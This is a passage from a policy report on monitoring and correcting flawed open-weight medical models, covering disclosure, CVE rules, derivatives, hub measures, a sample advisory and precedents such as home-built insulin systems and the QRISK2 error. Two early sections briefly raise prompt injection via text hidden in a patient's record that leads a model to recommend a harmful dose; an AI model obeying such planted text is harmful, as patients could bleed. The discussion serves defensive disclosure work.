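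Log4j had active maintainers, a replacement that worked much like the old version, and scanners that recognised it by name. A compressed medical model on a hobbyist's page has none of these, so its users would probably correct their copies more slowly.

### Who receives the report

A popular open-source project normally publishes a private address for security reports. For a medical model, a report could go to the releaser, the hub or whoever uploaded an altered copy. On Hugging Face, anyone can report a model from its page and give a reason, such as "not working" or an ethical issue. The report opens a public discussion, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*.

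Reporting a dosing error publicly is mostly an advantage, because nobody is waiting to exploit it and doctors may follow the wrong advice until they hear about it. A public report would be a serious mistake for a flaw like Log4Shell, which attackers could exploit. A private report also makes sense for a dosing error that someone could trigger deliberately, for example by hiding instructions in a patient's record.

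Triage is harder because a model may give a wrong dose in only two runs out of 50, whereas a software flaw usually either works or doesn't. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, note that a problem with a model has to meet a threshold of statistical validity before it counts as a flaw. Whoever triages the report therefore needs the exact file, enough test runs and a clinician who knows the right answer. Google can provide all of these, but someone who compresses models as a hobby probably can't.

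An app maker whose product is a medical device is in a better position, since FDA requires device companies to run programmes for receiving reports of security flaws. The app maker must also investigate complaints about wrong answers, so it should have staff for both tasks.

### Whether a wrong dose is a vulnerability

The rules for CVE numbers don't exclude AI. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, the type of technology can't be the only reason to grant or refuse a number. But to get one, a flaw must be either a weakness that someone can exploit to damage a product's confidentiality, integrity or availability, or behaviour that lets someone violate a security policy.

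A wrong dose of enoxaparin doesn't fit the CVE definition of a vulnerability. In computer security, integrity means protection against unauthorised changes, and nobody has changed anything, so the wrong answer doesn't count as damage to the model's integrity. Suppose instead that an attacker hides a line of text in the patient's record that makes the model recommend the same wrong dose. The patient would bleed just as badly, but this flaw could get a CVE number. The number would probably go to the app that passed the text to the model. Minutes from the CVE Board (2025) describe a draft guide to AI flaws whose drafters found that most of these flaws arise in applications, not in the models themselves.

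NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that models should almost never get CVE numbers. The two tests it proposes are whether the model has failed in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific enough to one model that a number would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA thinks the answer to both is almost always no, though deliberately poisoned training data may be an exception.

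That description fits most attacks on AI, which work on nearly every model, but not the faulty 4-bit copy in the enoxaparin case. The error is in one file, and users could fix it by switching to another, so a public number for it would be useful. The only CVE requirement it doesn't meet is that the flaw concern security. This suggests that clinical errors need their own public numbers, outside the CVE list.

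The basic CVSS severity score combines the ease of an attack with the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. A dosing error damages none of these, so it scores 0 even if patients die. The 2023 version has an optional safety field that doesn't change the basic score.

The CVE system also has little spare capacity. Submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in April 2026 the US standards agency NIST gave up its goal of fully analysing every flaw, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST shifts National Vulnerability Database to risk-based triage* (2026). GitHub, one of more than 530 organisations that can issue CVE numbers, had issued more than 7,000 in 2026 when Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported on the backlog. Even security problems in AI projects rarely get a CVE number. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) found 312,868 security discussions on Hugging Face and GitHub,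 fewer than 0.1% of which had one.

Some of the CVE rules would be worth copying, though. Products that share the same vulnerable code share one number, which would suit derivatives that share the same faulty weights. The supplier gets the first chance to assign a number, but if the flaw is already public and the supplier doesn't respond within 72 hours, someone else decides whether to assign one. A similar rule would prevent an absent uploader from blocking an advisory.

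### What counts as a fix

Retraining a model to correct an error changes many weights at once, so unrelated answers may change too, whereas repairing a line of code usually leaves the rest of a program working as before. Research cited in *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that an update can make individual answers worse while average performance improves.

Suppose a model answers 8,000 of 10,000 test questions correctly. Its releaser retrains it to fix the enoxaparin error, and 700 wrong answers become right while 400 right ones become wrong. The new version scores 83% instead of 80%, so the releaser can truthfully call it more accurate in the release notes. But it now gets 400 questions wrong that the old version got right, and doctors at a hospital that installs it may have learned to trust the model on those questions. The releaser should publish the list of those 400 questions along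 with the average score.

The easiest fix depends on where the error came from. If compression caused it, users can switch to a less compressed file, provided their machine has enough memory. An app maker can add ordinary code that checks each dose against the patient's kidney function. This is often the best fix for a dosing error, because the code does the same thing every time and a pharmacist can check it, but it protects only that app's users. Retraining is the only one of these fixes that corrects the model itself, and it is the slowest. If the app is an authorised device, its maker has to test the new version and may need the regulator's approval before customers get it.

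### Why derivatives keep the flaw

Building a Java program that uses Log4j normally fetches the library, so a developer can get the fix by changing a version number. A fine-tuned model, however, is a new file made from its parent's weights, so correcting the parent later does not change it.

To repair the derivative properly, its developer has to repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected parent. That requires the original training examples, which a hospital may have deleted for privacy reasons, and someone who remembers how the fine-tuning was done. A shortcut is to subtract the parent's old weights from its corrected ones and add the difference to the derivative's weights. This sometimes transfers the correction, but the result needs testing before anyone relies on it for drug doses.

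Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) show in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* that even an easy repair rarely spreads. They traced 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a security scanner had flagged, often because the file format can run hidden code when someone opens the model. Developers had fine-tuned 136 of these into 419 derivatives. One of the 136, the medical model medalpaca-7b, has 32 fine-tuned versions.

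The most widely used flagged model, apart from test files, is a small program for judging the mood of a text. It has 24 derivatives, and only four of them had moved to a safer file format. Converting a file takes minutes and leaves the model's answers unchanged, so the other 20 developers had little reason to wait, apart from not knowing or not caring. A dosing repair would ask far more of them. (A flag doesn't prove that a file is malicious, and most of the derivatives had never been scanned.)

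Developers are also slow to change the models their software uses. In *When AI Models Become Dependencies*, Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026) followed 323 open-source projects through 4,988 releases. The projects changed their models in 406 of 2,814 steps from one release to the next, about a third as often as they changed their software libraries. They also tended to add new models without removing old ones, so a project could install a corrected model and keep using the faulty one for another task.

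### New systems for reporting AI flaws

Several groups have tried to build something like the CVE process for AI. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) gives each problem a number and accepts poor performance as a category, so in principle it could list a dosing error. But it had only 40 public entries, all from 2022 and 2023, when *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) described it.

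The most developed attempt is FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting form. To design it, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 existing systems run by AI companies, security agencies and incident databases. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Most forms asked for little more than the model's name, although developers said they also needed its version and how the person had accessed it. Recipients rarely passed reports on, so someone who found a flaw in five companies' models had to fill in five forms.

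FLARE-AI has up to 30 questions, six of which are required. It produces a machine-readable report, and the reporter chooses the recipients from a list of developers, security agencies and databases. Hugging Face, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were among those who helped develop FLARE-AI. The family doctor in the enoxaparin case could use it to reach several of the right people in one evening.

The doctor would still have to write to the FDA separately, because FLARE-AI doesn't prepare reports for particular regulators. None of the 12 systems belongs to a health agency. The form doesn't yet cover flaws that pass from one model to another through fine-tuning, which Longpre and colleagues leave for future work.

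*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes that a coordination centre label each report with the models it concerns and let anyone subscribe to a label. This could help with derivatives, because a hospital that had fine-tuned MedGemma 2 could subscribe to "MedGemma 2" without telling Google that it uses the model. The hospital would have to know about the service and sign up before anything went wrong, but it would need to sign up only once.

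In a related pilot that the CVE Program began on 1 April 2026, companies that build on other people's software can add a statement to a CVE record about how the flaw affects their own products, according to the program's *CVE Announce* (2026). Developers of medical derivatives could add similar statements to a list of clinical errors. One might report that its model has the dosing flaw, and another that it tested 300 doses and found no problem.

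### Component lists that name models

Scanners can alert the owner of a program only if they can identify its components. Many companies therefore keep a software bill of materials, which lists every component in a product. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, can now include AI models. A hospital with such a list for each of its tools could search for a faulty model in minutes.

These lists lack most of the information that would make them useful for safety. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used an automatic tool to generate lists for 97,940 Hugging Face models, each with more than 100 downloads. Every list had the required fields, such as the model's name. The fields for limitations, safety risks and responsible use were often weak or empty, because the tool could only copy what the model's page contained. A hospital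 could learn from such a list that it runs a certain model, but it would rarely learn the model's weaknesses.

The lists also don't connect a flaw in a parent model to its derivatives. According to *TAIBOM* (2025), CycloneDX can attach a known flaw to a component but not to the models that depend on it. The paper proposes a format with signed links between a system's weights, code and settings. Until such links are common, a scanner that finds "CardioNote 3" in a hospital's list won't detect that it derives from a faulty copy of another model. For compressed copies, the list also needs the file hash.

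### What a hub can do

A hub can't change a file on someone's laptop, but it controls the page where most people get the file. Its options differ mainly in whom they miss:

| Measure | Whom it reaches | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Warning on the model's page | People who visit the page | People who already have the file, and programs that fetch it without displaying the page |
| Lower place in search results | People choosing a model | Anyone who already has the file or a direct link |
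| Access gate | New downloaders, who must log in and accept terms | People who already have the file or get it elsewhere |
| Removal | New downloaders | People who already have the file or get it elsewhere |
| Notice to logged-in downloaders | Account holders who fetched the file | Anonymous downloaders, colleagues who received a copy, and users of derivatives |

ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* reproduces an archived version, from August 2026, of the platform's April 2025 content policy. Under that policy, after reviewing a report, Hugging Face may lower the content's ranking, add a "Not for All Audiences" tag, disable access, suspend the account or ask the uploader to change the content. The list is open-ended, but it doesn't mention messaging people who have already downloaded a file.

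The existing tag would make a poor medical warning. According to Hugging Face, it puts a pop-up in front of the page, which a visitor can dismiss by clicking "View Content". The tag does not address accuracy, so a doctor would probably take it for a warning about explicit material. A useful label would state the error and link to the advisory.

Removal is the strongest measure but can backfire. In 2025, the model-sharing site Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models that imitated real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 such models to Hugging Face. Removing a faulty medical model would also remove the page where its users might look for a warning, along with the hash they need to identify their copy. Blocking the download but leaving the page up would be better. Similarly, maintainers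 on Python's package store can "yank" a faulty release, and installers then skip it unless someone asks for that exact version.

A notice to downloaders is the closest a hub can come to a recall letter. For a gated model such as MedGemma 2, Google already has the email addresses and could send a notice today. For ungated models, Hugging Face would have to send it, using its records of which accounts downloaded the file.

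The releaser can also replace the faulty file on the same page. Many programs check the hub when they start and download the new version unless a developer has set them to keep a particular one. This corrects some copies without anyone reading an advisory, but it also delivers any new errors that the fix introduces. A hospital that has tested one version will normally lock its system to that version, so it keeps the original error until somebody tells it about the fix.

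### A sample advisory

The advisory below is for an invented model with the same error as the copy in the enoxaparin case. Its layout is based on software advisories, with additions for patients who have already received the wrong dose.

| ExampleMed 4B | Wrong enoxaparin dose in severe kidney disease |
|---|---|
| Advisory number | OM-2026-0001, published 5 December 2026 |
| Severity | High: can cause serious bleeding |
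| Affected file | examplemed-4b-q4.gguf, with a SHA-256 hash that begins 7c1e04b9 |
| Possibly affected | Any model that someone trained, merged or converted from this file, and other 4-bit versions of ExampleMed 4B |
| Problem | For patients with creatinine clearance below 30 ml/min, the model often recommends treatment doses of 1 mg/kg every 12 hours. The correct dose is 1 mg/kg once a day. |
| Evidence | Wrong in 281 of 343 test questions (82%). The uncompressed model was wrong in 7 (2%). |
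| What to do now | Do not use this file for drug doses. Check every current enoxaparin patient whose dose came from it. |
| Fix | Use the 8-bit file, which was wrong in 9 of the 343 questions. It needs about twice the memory. Continue to check doses against the drug's label. |
| Side effects of the fix | In 2,000 questions on other subjects, 31 answers that were right are now wrong. The full list is on the model's page. |
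| If a patient was harmed | Keep the file and the conversation, and report the case to the national regulator and to the address on the model's page. |

Most software advisories have nothing like the line about current patients, but it is the most urgent line in this one. Replacing the file protects future patients, but it doesn't change the treatment of someone who is already due another injection this evening.

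To estimate how many users this advisory would reach, suppose that 10,000 copies of the file and its derivatives are in use, and that the hub emails everyone who was logged in when they downloaded it. Suppose also that half of those people read the email, and that a few of the others hear about the problem from the model's page, a colleague or the news. These figures are all guesses.

| How the user got the model | Copies in use | Share who see the advisory | Users who see it |
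|---|---|---|---|
| From the hub, logged in | 3,000 | 50% | 1,500 |
| From the hub, not logged in | 5,000 | 5% | 250 |
| From a colleague, another site or a derivative | 2,000 | 2% | 40 |
| All | 10,000 | 18% | 1,790 |

If 60% of those who see the advisory act on it, they correct 1,074 copies, or about 11%. The other 8,926 stay in use. Most of these corrections depend on the email. Without it, if only 5% of the logged-in users heard about the problem, the total would fall to 264.

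The biggest gap in warning users is among people who downloaded the file without logging in, often through a chat program. If those programs checked each file's hash against a public list of advisories and showed a warning to half of these users, 2,500 of them would see it instead of 250. The number of corrected copies would then rise to 2,424, or 24%.

The share of patients protected could be much higher than the share of copies corrected. Suppose that 50 of the logged-in copies run on hospital servers and produce half of the model's answers. If all 50 hospitals act on the original email and everyone else behaves as before, about 55% of the faulty answers stop, even though 89% of the copies are still in use. Most of the remaining faulty answers would go to doctors working alone and to patients at home.

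## Earlier medical software shared without a manufacturer

Since about 2015, people with type 1 diabetes have used free software to build their own automatic insulin systems. Too much insulin can kill, and for years no company was responsible for these systems. They are the closest precedent for open medical models. Their safety record is good, but partly for reasons that don't apply to a model running on a doctor's laptop.

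### How home-built insulin systems work

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, so they have to take it. Many wear a pump that delivers a steady background dose, plus larger doses at meals. Many also wear a continuous glucose monitor, a sensor that sends a reading every five minutes. In the early 2010s, no company sold a system that used these readings to both raise and lower the pump's insulin delivery, so patients and parents often adjusted it themselves during the night.

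In 2013 some of them formed a community called #WeAreNotWaiting, which produced OpenAPS in 2015, according to *Efficient Closed Loop Simulation of Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas Systems*. Loop, for iPhones, dates from the same year. AndroidAPS later brought the OpenAPS method to Android phones.

The basic method is simple arithmetic that OpenAPS publishes in full:

predicted glucose = current glucose − (insulin sensitivity × insulin still active)

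Suppose a woman's glucose is 160 mg/dL and falling, one unit of insulin lowers it by 40, and 2.5 units from dinner are still active. The software predicts a glucose of 160 − (40 × 2.5) = 60, which is dangerously low, so it reduces her background insulin for the next half hour. It repeats the calculation with each new reading. Newer versions also adjust for meals and for glucose that rises or falls faster than expected.

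The developers published code and instructions instead of a finished product, so each user had to assemble the system. *Efficient Closed Loop Simulation* gives this as the reason that neither the FDA nor any other authority regulates OpenAPS. In 2019, Oliver, Reddy and colleagues, some of whom worked for device makers, wrote in *Open source automated insulin delivery* that the legal and risk frameworks for home-built systems were still undefined.

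Companies now sell similar systems in many countries, but some people still build their own because of cost or preference. *Initiation of Hybrid Closed‐Loop Artificial Pancreas System Improves Glycemic Control*, a case report from January 2026, notes that no commercial system was approved in China, so patients and hospitals there had to use home-built ones.

### Safety limits and public bug reports

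The OpenAPS developers assumed that their software would sometimes fail, and limited the damage it could do. The original version can only change the pump's background rate of insulin, not give a single large dose, so sending the same command twice by mistake makes that rate last slightly longer instead of doubling the insulin.

The software also limits the rate to the lowest of three numbers: the pump's maximum, three times the highest background rate in the user's daily schedule, and four times the current scheduled rate. If those are 5, 3 and 3.2 units an hour, the limit is 3. If the software wrongly delivered 3 units an hour for half an hour when the woman needed 0.8, she would get 1.1 extra units, which would lower her glucose by about 44 mg/dL. According to OpenAPS, a user can correct such an error by eating sugar, but this assumes the user is awake or that an alarm wakes them.

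A later version does give small doses at mealtimes, but each is at most a third of the insulin the software calculates the user needs. If two controllers sent a dose at the same moment, the user would still get at most two thirds of that amount.

AndroidAPS adds fixed limits for each type of patient. The maximum background insulin rate is 2 units an hour for a child and 10 for most adults (AndroidAPS's *OpenAPS features*). New users must also work through a series of objectives, and the app adjusts insulin automatically only from the seventh onwards (AndroidAPS's *Key AAPS features*). Anyone who can edit the code can remove these restrictions, but most people have no reason to.

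Users and volunteer developers do most of the monitoring. *Fully closed-loop systems* (Lal, Braune and colleagues, 2026), a review partly by OpenAPS developers, says there is no dedicated support line, so people ask for help in online groups. It adds that each project publicly lists its known faults and fixes on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and that regulators' databases in the United States and Europe contain reports of harm involving automated insulin systems of all kinds. Many users also upload their glucose and insulin data so that a partner or parent can watch it from another room.

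Fixes reach Loop users partly because Apple makes iPhone apps built with a paid developer account expire after a year. Model weights never expire, but Loop users have to rebuild the app to keep using it, and they can pick up the newest code when they do.

### FDA's warning in 2019

In May 2019 FDA warned patients and clinicians against using unauthorised diabetes devices, including automated dosing systems. It had received one report of a serious adverse event, in which such a system gave a patient an insulin overdose that required medical care. FDA asked people to report further cases to MedWatch.

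The patient had combined an authorised sensor with unauthorised software and an unauthorised dosing system. The software converted the sensor's signal into glucose values and passed them to the dosing system, which gave too much insulin in response to repeated incorrect high values. FDA couldn't tell whether the software had calculated the values incorrectly or the dosing system had misread them, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *FDA Safety Communication* (2019). Nobody had tested the parts together, and no company was responsible for the combination. An investigator would have the same trouble tracing an error if someone had connected a MedGemma derivative to a chat program and a records system.

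One report couldn't show how often these combinations caused overdoses. It was reasonable to warn that nobody had properly evaluated them, but the warning was weak evidence that they were more dangerous than ordinary insulin treatment, which also causes overdoses. Comparing the risks required studies of the users.

### The Loop study and the CREATE trial

The main study of Loop is *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* (Lum, Bailey and colleagues, 2021). The researchers recruited new users in the United States between January and August 2019 and followed each for six months. The analysis included 558 people aged 1 to 71. Participants set up Loop on their own or with the community's instructions, and the researchers gave no advice on how to use it.

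During the study, Loop continuously sent glucose and insulin data through users' phones to Tidepool, a nonprofit that stores diabetes data. Participants also received a weekly message asking about device problems and serious events, and a monthly request to export a report of the app's version and settings. Investigators could therefore check what the software had done without relying on anyone's memory.

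| | Before Loop | During six months with Loop |
|---|---|---|
| Time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL | 67% | 73% |
| Median time below 54 mg/dL | 0.40% | 0.36% |
| Severe low blood sugar, per 100 person-years | 181 | 18.7 |

"Severe" meant the person was too confused or ill to treat themselves. Thirty-five people had 51 such events, five of which involved a seizure or loss of consciousness. Lum and colleagues attributed one of the 51 to Loop. They confirmed no cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by too little insulin.

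The tenfold fall in severe events is much less certain than it looks. The count before Loop relied on participants' unchecked recall of the previous three months, while researchers reviewed each event during the study against a definition. Roughly two thirds of the events before Loop came from 29 participants, about 5% of the group. Some participants may have started Loop because they had just had a bad few months, and would have improved anyway. The study had no comparison group to test this.

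The participants weren't typical patients either. Of those who gave their household income, 70% reported at least $100,000 a year, and most participants had good glucose control before they started. Even these motivated volunteers provided incomplete safety data. Lum and colleagues left out 241 of the 799 people who enrolled, nearly all because they had sent too little data or none. Another 77 stopped sending Loop data before the six months ended, and for 62 of them nobody knows whether they had stopped using Loop or only stopped sharing data.

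Loop users also needed a small radio called a RileyLink to pass commands from the phone to the pump. The seller's order history suggested that Loop had about 9,000 users worldwide by February 2020, a figure Lum and colleagues call a maximum in one passage and a minimum in another. The researchers advertised the study to people as they ordered the radio. Nobody has to buy such a part to run MedGemma, so there is no similar order list for counting users or recruiting them.

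CREATE, the first randomised trial of an open-source system, had the comparison group that the Loop study lacked. *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes* (Burnside, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) reports results for 97 children and adults, of whom 44 used a modified version of AndroidAPS and 53 used a pump and glucose monitor that didn't communicate with each other. Over 24 weeks, time in the target glucose range rose from 61.2% to 71.2% in the AndroidAPS group and fell from 57.7% to 54.5% in the other group. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points, or 3 hours and 21 minutes a day. Nobody in either group had severe low blood sugar or ketoacidosis. Two people left the AndroidAPS group because of connection problems.

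The trial provides convincing evidence on glucose control but was too small to provide much evidence about rare harms. Forty-four people over 24 weeks is about 20 person-years. In the Loop study, seizures or loss of consciousness occurred 1.8 times per 100 person-years. At that rate, a group this size would have about a 70% chance of having no such events in 24 weeks. Everyone in the AndroidAPS group also used the same software, pump and sensor, while people outside the trial combine many versions and devices.

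More recent evidence on glucose control is consistent with this. Hejla, Hawke and colleagues (2026), in *Open-source automated insulin delivery shows comparable glycemic outcomes*, compared young people in British Columbia who used open-source systems with others who used a commercial one, and found similar glucose control.

### Tidepool Loop and its manufacturer

Tidepool turned Loop into a regulated product, which the FDA cleared in January 2023. Tidepool describes hundreds of code reviews and thousands of tests before clearance. Tidepool Loop requires a prescription, is limited to people aged 6 and over, and works only with sensors and pumps that meet set criteria, according to the American College of Physicians' *FDA clears marketing of mobile app for automated insulin dosing* (2023). Lum and colleagues had expected their results to support the application, and some of the group worked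 for Tidepool, which gave those members an interest in a good result.

The app did not reach patients after it was cleared. Medtronic and Tidepool stopped work on a compatible pump in 2023, and Insulet put its resources into its own system, according to DiabetesWise, an information site about diabetes devices. In the Loop study, 90% of the people had used only Insulet's Omnipod pump. The algorithm later reached the market in a different pump system, twiist. MedTech Dive reports that the engineering company Deka obtained the clearance for twiist and Sequel Med Tech sells it.

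Device law then applied in full, including all of a manufacturer's duties. Prescriptions create a record of who has the system, and FDA's criteria for compatible parts reduce the risk of an untested combination like the one in the 2019 overdose.

A manufacturer can also keep studying its customers. *Real-World Use of Control-IQ Technology Is Associated with a Lower Rate* (Graham, Mueller and colleagues, 2024), whose researchers included staff of the pump maker Tandem, followed new users of Tandem's system and compared their rates of severe events with historical data. Its design has much the same weakness as the Loop study's, because neither had a group using something else at the same time. Having a manufacturer didn't make the science better, but it did make someone responsible for continuing to collect data after the study ended.

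These duties cover the product, but not the copies of Loop that people still build from the free code. Some users have good reason to stay with unregulated software because it has features that companies don't yet offer. Lal and colleagues report that only systems using the OpenAPS algorithm currently let people eat without telling the software about the meal, and that no commercial system has clearance for this. People would likewise keep using earlier downloads of MedGemma after a regulated version came out, and some would prefer them.

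### The QRISK2 error in British general practice

QRISK2 is a formula that estimates a patient's chance of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. British family doctors use the result to decide whether to offer cholesterol-lowering statins. ClinRisk, the company behind the formula, published it as free code. In April 2016, the software supplier TPP found that the QRISK2 calculator in SystmOne, its patient record system, was giving wrong scores.

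The QRISK2 formula was correct, but SystmOne recorded diagnoses in one set of medical codes and QRISK2 used another, and the translation between them contained errors. TPP also said that some codes were missing from the tool before it went into SystmOne, according to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016). If the code for an illness that raises the risk did not reach the calculator, the patient's score would be too low. Doctors who cleared the form and typed in the details themselves got the correct score.

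Scores could have been wrong since 2009. Any doctor could have checked a score against the online calculator, which worked properly, but most errors were small, and a risk of 9% looks as plausible as one of 11%. Such an error could affect treatment, because guidelines recommend offering statins to patients whose risk is above 10% if lifestyle changes don't help.

Once TPP knew about the error, it could act on every copy of the calculator. It disabled the tool throughout SystmOne at the direction of the MHRA, Britain's device regulator, and doctors who tried to use it saw an error message (Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors*). By June, TPP had corrected and restored the tool. TPP estimated that the error affected 260,000 to 270,000 patients, or about 100 in each of 2,600 practices. Pulse, a magazine for family doctors, later reported that the number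 was closer to 300,000.

TPP could identify those patients because SystmOne held both the old scores and the information needed to calculate new ones. NHS England's letter to practices, which appears in Pulse's *In full*, describes reports that sorted patients into four groups. The most urgent group included people not taking statins whose score had risen from below 20% to 20% or more. Another group was already taking statins but now scored below 10%. For patients who had moved to a practice with different software, a national health data agency traced the new practice and sent it the old and new scores.

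MHRA (2016) judged the overall risk to patients to be low. That was probably right for the average patient, but it doesn't show how many people had a heart attack after a low score kept them off statins. The new scores couldn't show this either, because they used current data. A higher score might only mean that the patient was older, and statins had lowered the cholesterol of patients who were taking them.

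A list of names also doesn't guarantee that anyone acts on it. About half of the affected practices hadn't opened their lists when NHS England checked, according to Pulse's *Half of practices haven't begun reviews of incorrect QRISK scores*. In February 2017 the health service began paying practices £6.50 for each affected patient they reviewed, with money from TPP. Under NHS England's *Enhanced service specification* (2017), practices had until 31 October, 18 months after TPP found the error, to start any treatment that patients needed.

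ClinRisk's free code for QRISK3, the 2017 successor to QRISK2, carries a warning that the company can't stop someone from "getting the inputs wrong, or just poor programming". Users are responsible for checking their copy against the original. A similar notice on ClinRisk's 2013 diabetes formula mentioned only altered numbers, so the newer wording may be a response to the SystmOne error. Both notices are much like a model card that tells developers to validate a model for their own use. TPP, which makes SystmOne, had the staff to do that, but its calculator still gave wrong scores for years.

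A tool built on MedGemma 2 could fail this way if it looked up a patient's kidney result under the wrong code. Testing the weights in a laboratory wouldn't find the fault, because the fault wouldn't be in the weights.

### Where the comparison with open models breaks down

The insulin systems and QRISK2 each had some protection that a model on a doctor's laptop lacks:

| | Home-built insulin system | QRISK2 in SystmOne | Model on a doctor's laptop |
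|---|---|---|---|
| Who suffers from an error | The user, or the user's child | The doctor's patient | The doctor's patient |
| How the error shows | Glucose readings, within hours | Rarely, because a wrong score looks normal | Rarely, unless the doctor checks the answer |
| What record remains | Glucose and insulin data | The score and the medical record | At most, a saved conversation |
| Who can find others affected | User groups, by posting a warning | The supplier, by searching its records | Nobody |
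| Who can stop the software | Each user | The supplier, everywhere at once | The doctor |

Insulin users get feedback on their dosing software all day without looking for it. If the software gives too much insulin, the next few glucose readings fall, an alarm sounds and the user may start to shake or sweat. A patient who gets the wrong dose of enoxaparin has no such monitor, and bleeding may start days later.

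A Loop user who notices a problem chose the software, knows its version and can look up the fault on GitHub. When a doctor uses a medical model, the symptoms appear in the patient, who can't join a user group for software they have never heard of. The doctor could join one but can't freely post the patient's records there. Most people who discuss MedGemma on its hub page are developers, who may never meet a patient.

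OpenAPS is also far easier to understand than MedGemma 2. It used no machine learning, and its developers describe the original method as short enough to fit on a postcard. Users could follow each decision with the arithmetic they already used for their pump, and a fixed ceiling on the insulin rate protected against most of what could go wrong. A doctor can't work out from MedGemma 2's weights why it suggested a dose. An app maker can set a maximum dose for enoxaparin, but no similar limit would stop the model from calling a cancer harmless.

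The comparison works better for some uses than others. If people with diabetes asked an open model about their insulin doses, they would have glucose readings, a reason to report mistakes and a community that already knows how to investigate them. Someone who asks a model about a photo of a mole would have none of these, because a missed melanoma may cause no symptoms for months.

A hospital that runs a model on its own server is in a position closer to TPP's. It can switch the model off and, if it logs every answer with the patient's identity and the model file's hash, find everyone who received advice from the faulty version and run their questions through a corrected one. Its list would be less exact than TPP's because a language model's answers can vary from run to run, and clinicians would have to review the differences. Without a log of answers, the hospital would have to search the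 notes of every patient who might have been affected.

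## A monitoring arrangement that could work for open weights

TPP could correct QRISK2 everywhere at once because one company had the software, the scores and the patients' records. With an open medical model, the releaser has the original weights, the hub has the download records, and whoever runs the model has the questions and answers on their machines, if anyone saved them. The people who use the model clinically, the releaser or a public body could do the monitoring. Another view is that nobody can do it well enough, so releasers shouldn't publish the weights.

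### Making clinical users responsible

Whoever puts a model to clinical use should monitor it, because they decide what it does and can see what happens to the patient. A hospital that uses MedGemma 2 to suggest antibiotics can log every answer and switch the tool off the same day it finds a problem. It also saves money by using a free model, so it is fair to expect it to spend some of the savings on checking the results. Device law already leans toward this arrangement, which gives developers no new reason to stop releasing open models.

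The main objection is that many users can't do the work. Small hospitals may lack the staff, and even a large one usually sees too few cases of any one disease to detect a modest decline on its own.

Users also depend on others for information about AI tools. A US rule finalised in 2023 requires companies that sell certified health record software to disclose 31 facts about each AI tool they supply, including how they validated it. The US health department proposed dropping this requirement in January 2026. Michael Craige, a company founder, argues in The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* that this would only move the work to hospitals, each of which would have to investigate every tool itself. He would keep the disclosures and make them machine-readable, with version numbers. That would suit open models well, but the rule covers only tools supplied with the record software,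 not a model file that a hospital downloads itself.

A hospital without a statistician can still record which model file it runs, keep the model's answers and report errors, leaving others to test the model and pool the reports. This arrangement doesn't work for models run on a doctor's laptop or a patient's phone, where there is no organisation to keep the records.

### The releaser as a steward

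Every copy of a model, however altered, originates with a releaser, who knows how the model was trained and can correct the original weights. The releaser could act as a steward with light duties: publishing a contact address, keeping a list of versions with their hashes, replying to reports within a fixed time, and publishing an advisory when a flaw is confirmed. The releaser would not be responsible for what each user does with the model. EU law already has a steward role for open-source software, but that role concerns security and doesn't fit weights well.

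The usual objection is that even light duties would deter small releasers. A student who uploads a fine-tuned model for free may not want to answer letters about it for ten years. She might stop sharing her work or share it anonymously. Anonymous sharing would be worse for safety because nobody could contact her.

Exempting models with fewer than 200 downloads from monitoring would spare most releasers and lose little coverage, because these models make up more than half of those on Hugging Face but very little of the traffic. Download counts are noisy, so a high count should only prompt the hub to ask the releaser how the model is being used. A releaser who no longer wants to monitor a model should be able to hand the job to someone else or mark the model as unmaintained.

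Large releasers have a different reason to hesitate. Google carefully wrote its terms to keep regulators from treating it as a manufacturer, and its lawyers might worry that collecting reports of harm would make it look like one. Regulators could remove this worry by stating in guidance that running a contact point and publishing advisories don't make a releaser a manufacturer.

### A public body that accepts reports on any model

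A public body could accept reports about AI models whether or not the model is a medical device or anyone knows who released it. Doctors can already report liver damage from kava without knowing who made the capsules. This is the only arrangement that gives a patient with a model on their phone somewhere official to report harm. It would also bring together reports on models derived from the same original, so that one or two dosing errors at each of eight clinics could produce a safety signal.

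This arrangement would also help researchers. *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research* (Goodman and Morgan, 2026) warns that independent safety studies will depend on companies choosing to share their data. With an open model, researchers already have the weights, but no company has users' conversations with the model. A public body could ask people who report harm to share their conversations.

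One objection is cost. Ong and colleagues expect a strong monitoring programme for language models to be expensive because people use the models for so many purposes, including unapproved ones. A body that accepts everything would also receive many unusable reports, such as complaints about "the AI" with no file, date or question. The body can start small, though, and investigate only reports with enough detail to rerun the case.

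The more serious objection is that monitoring could become surveillance. Many people run a model on their own machine because they don't want anyone to see their questions about depression, pregnancy or HIV. A regulator that wanted good exposure figures might require chat programs to report each use. Even a list of who has downloaded a medical model could embarrass people if it leaked.

Most of the arrangement can work without tracking users. Reports come only from people who choose to send them. The chat program can warn users without revealing what is on their phones, because it can download the complete list of faulty files and compare the hashes on the phone. A SHA-256 hash takes up 32 bytes, so a list of 10,000 faulty files would be about 320 kilobytes, smaller than most photos. However, this privacy means that nobody learns how many people use the model, which is the denominator needed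 to calculate how often problems occur.

### Restricting release

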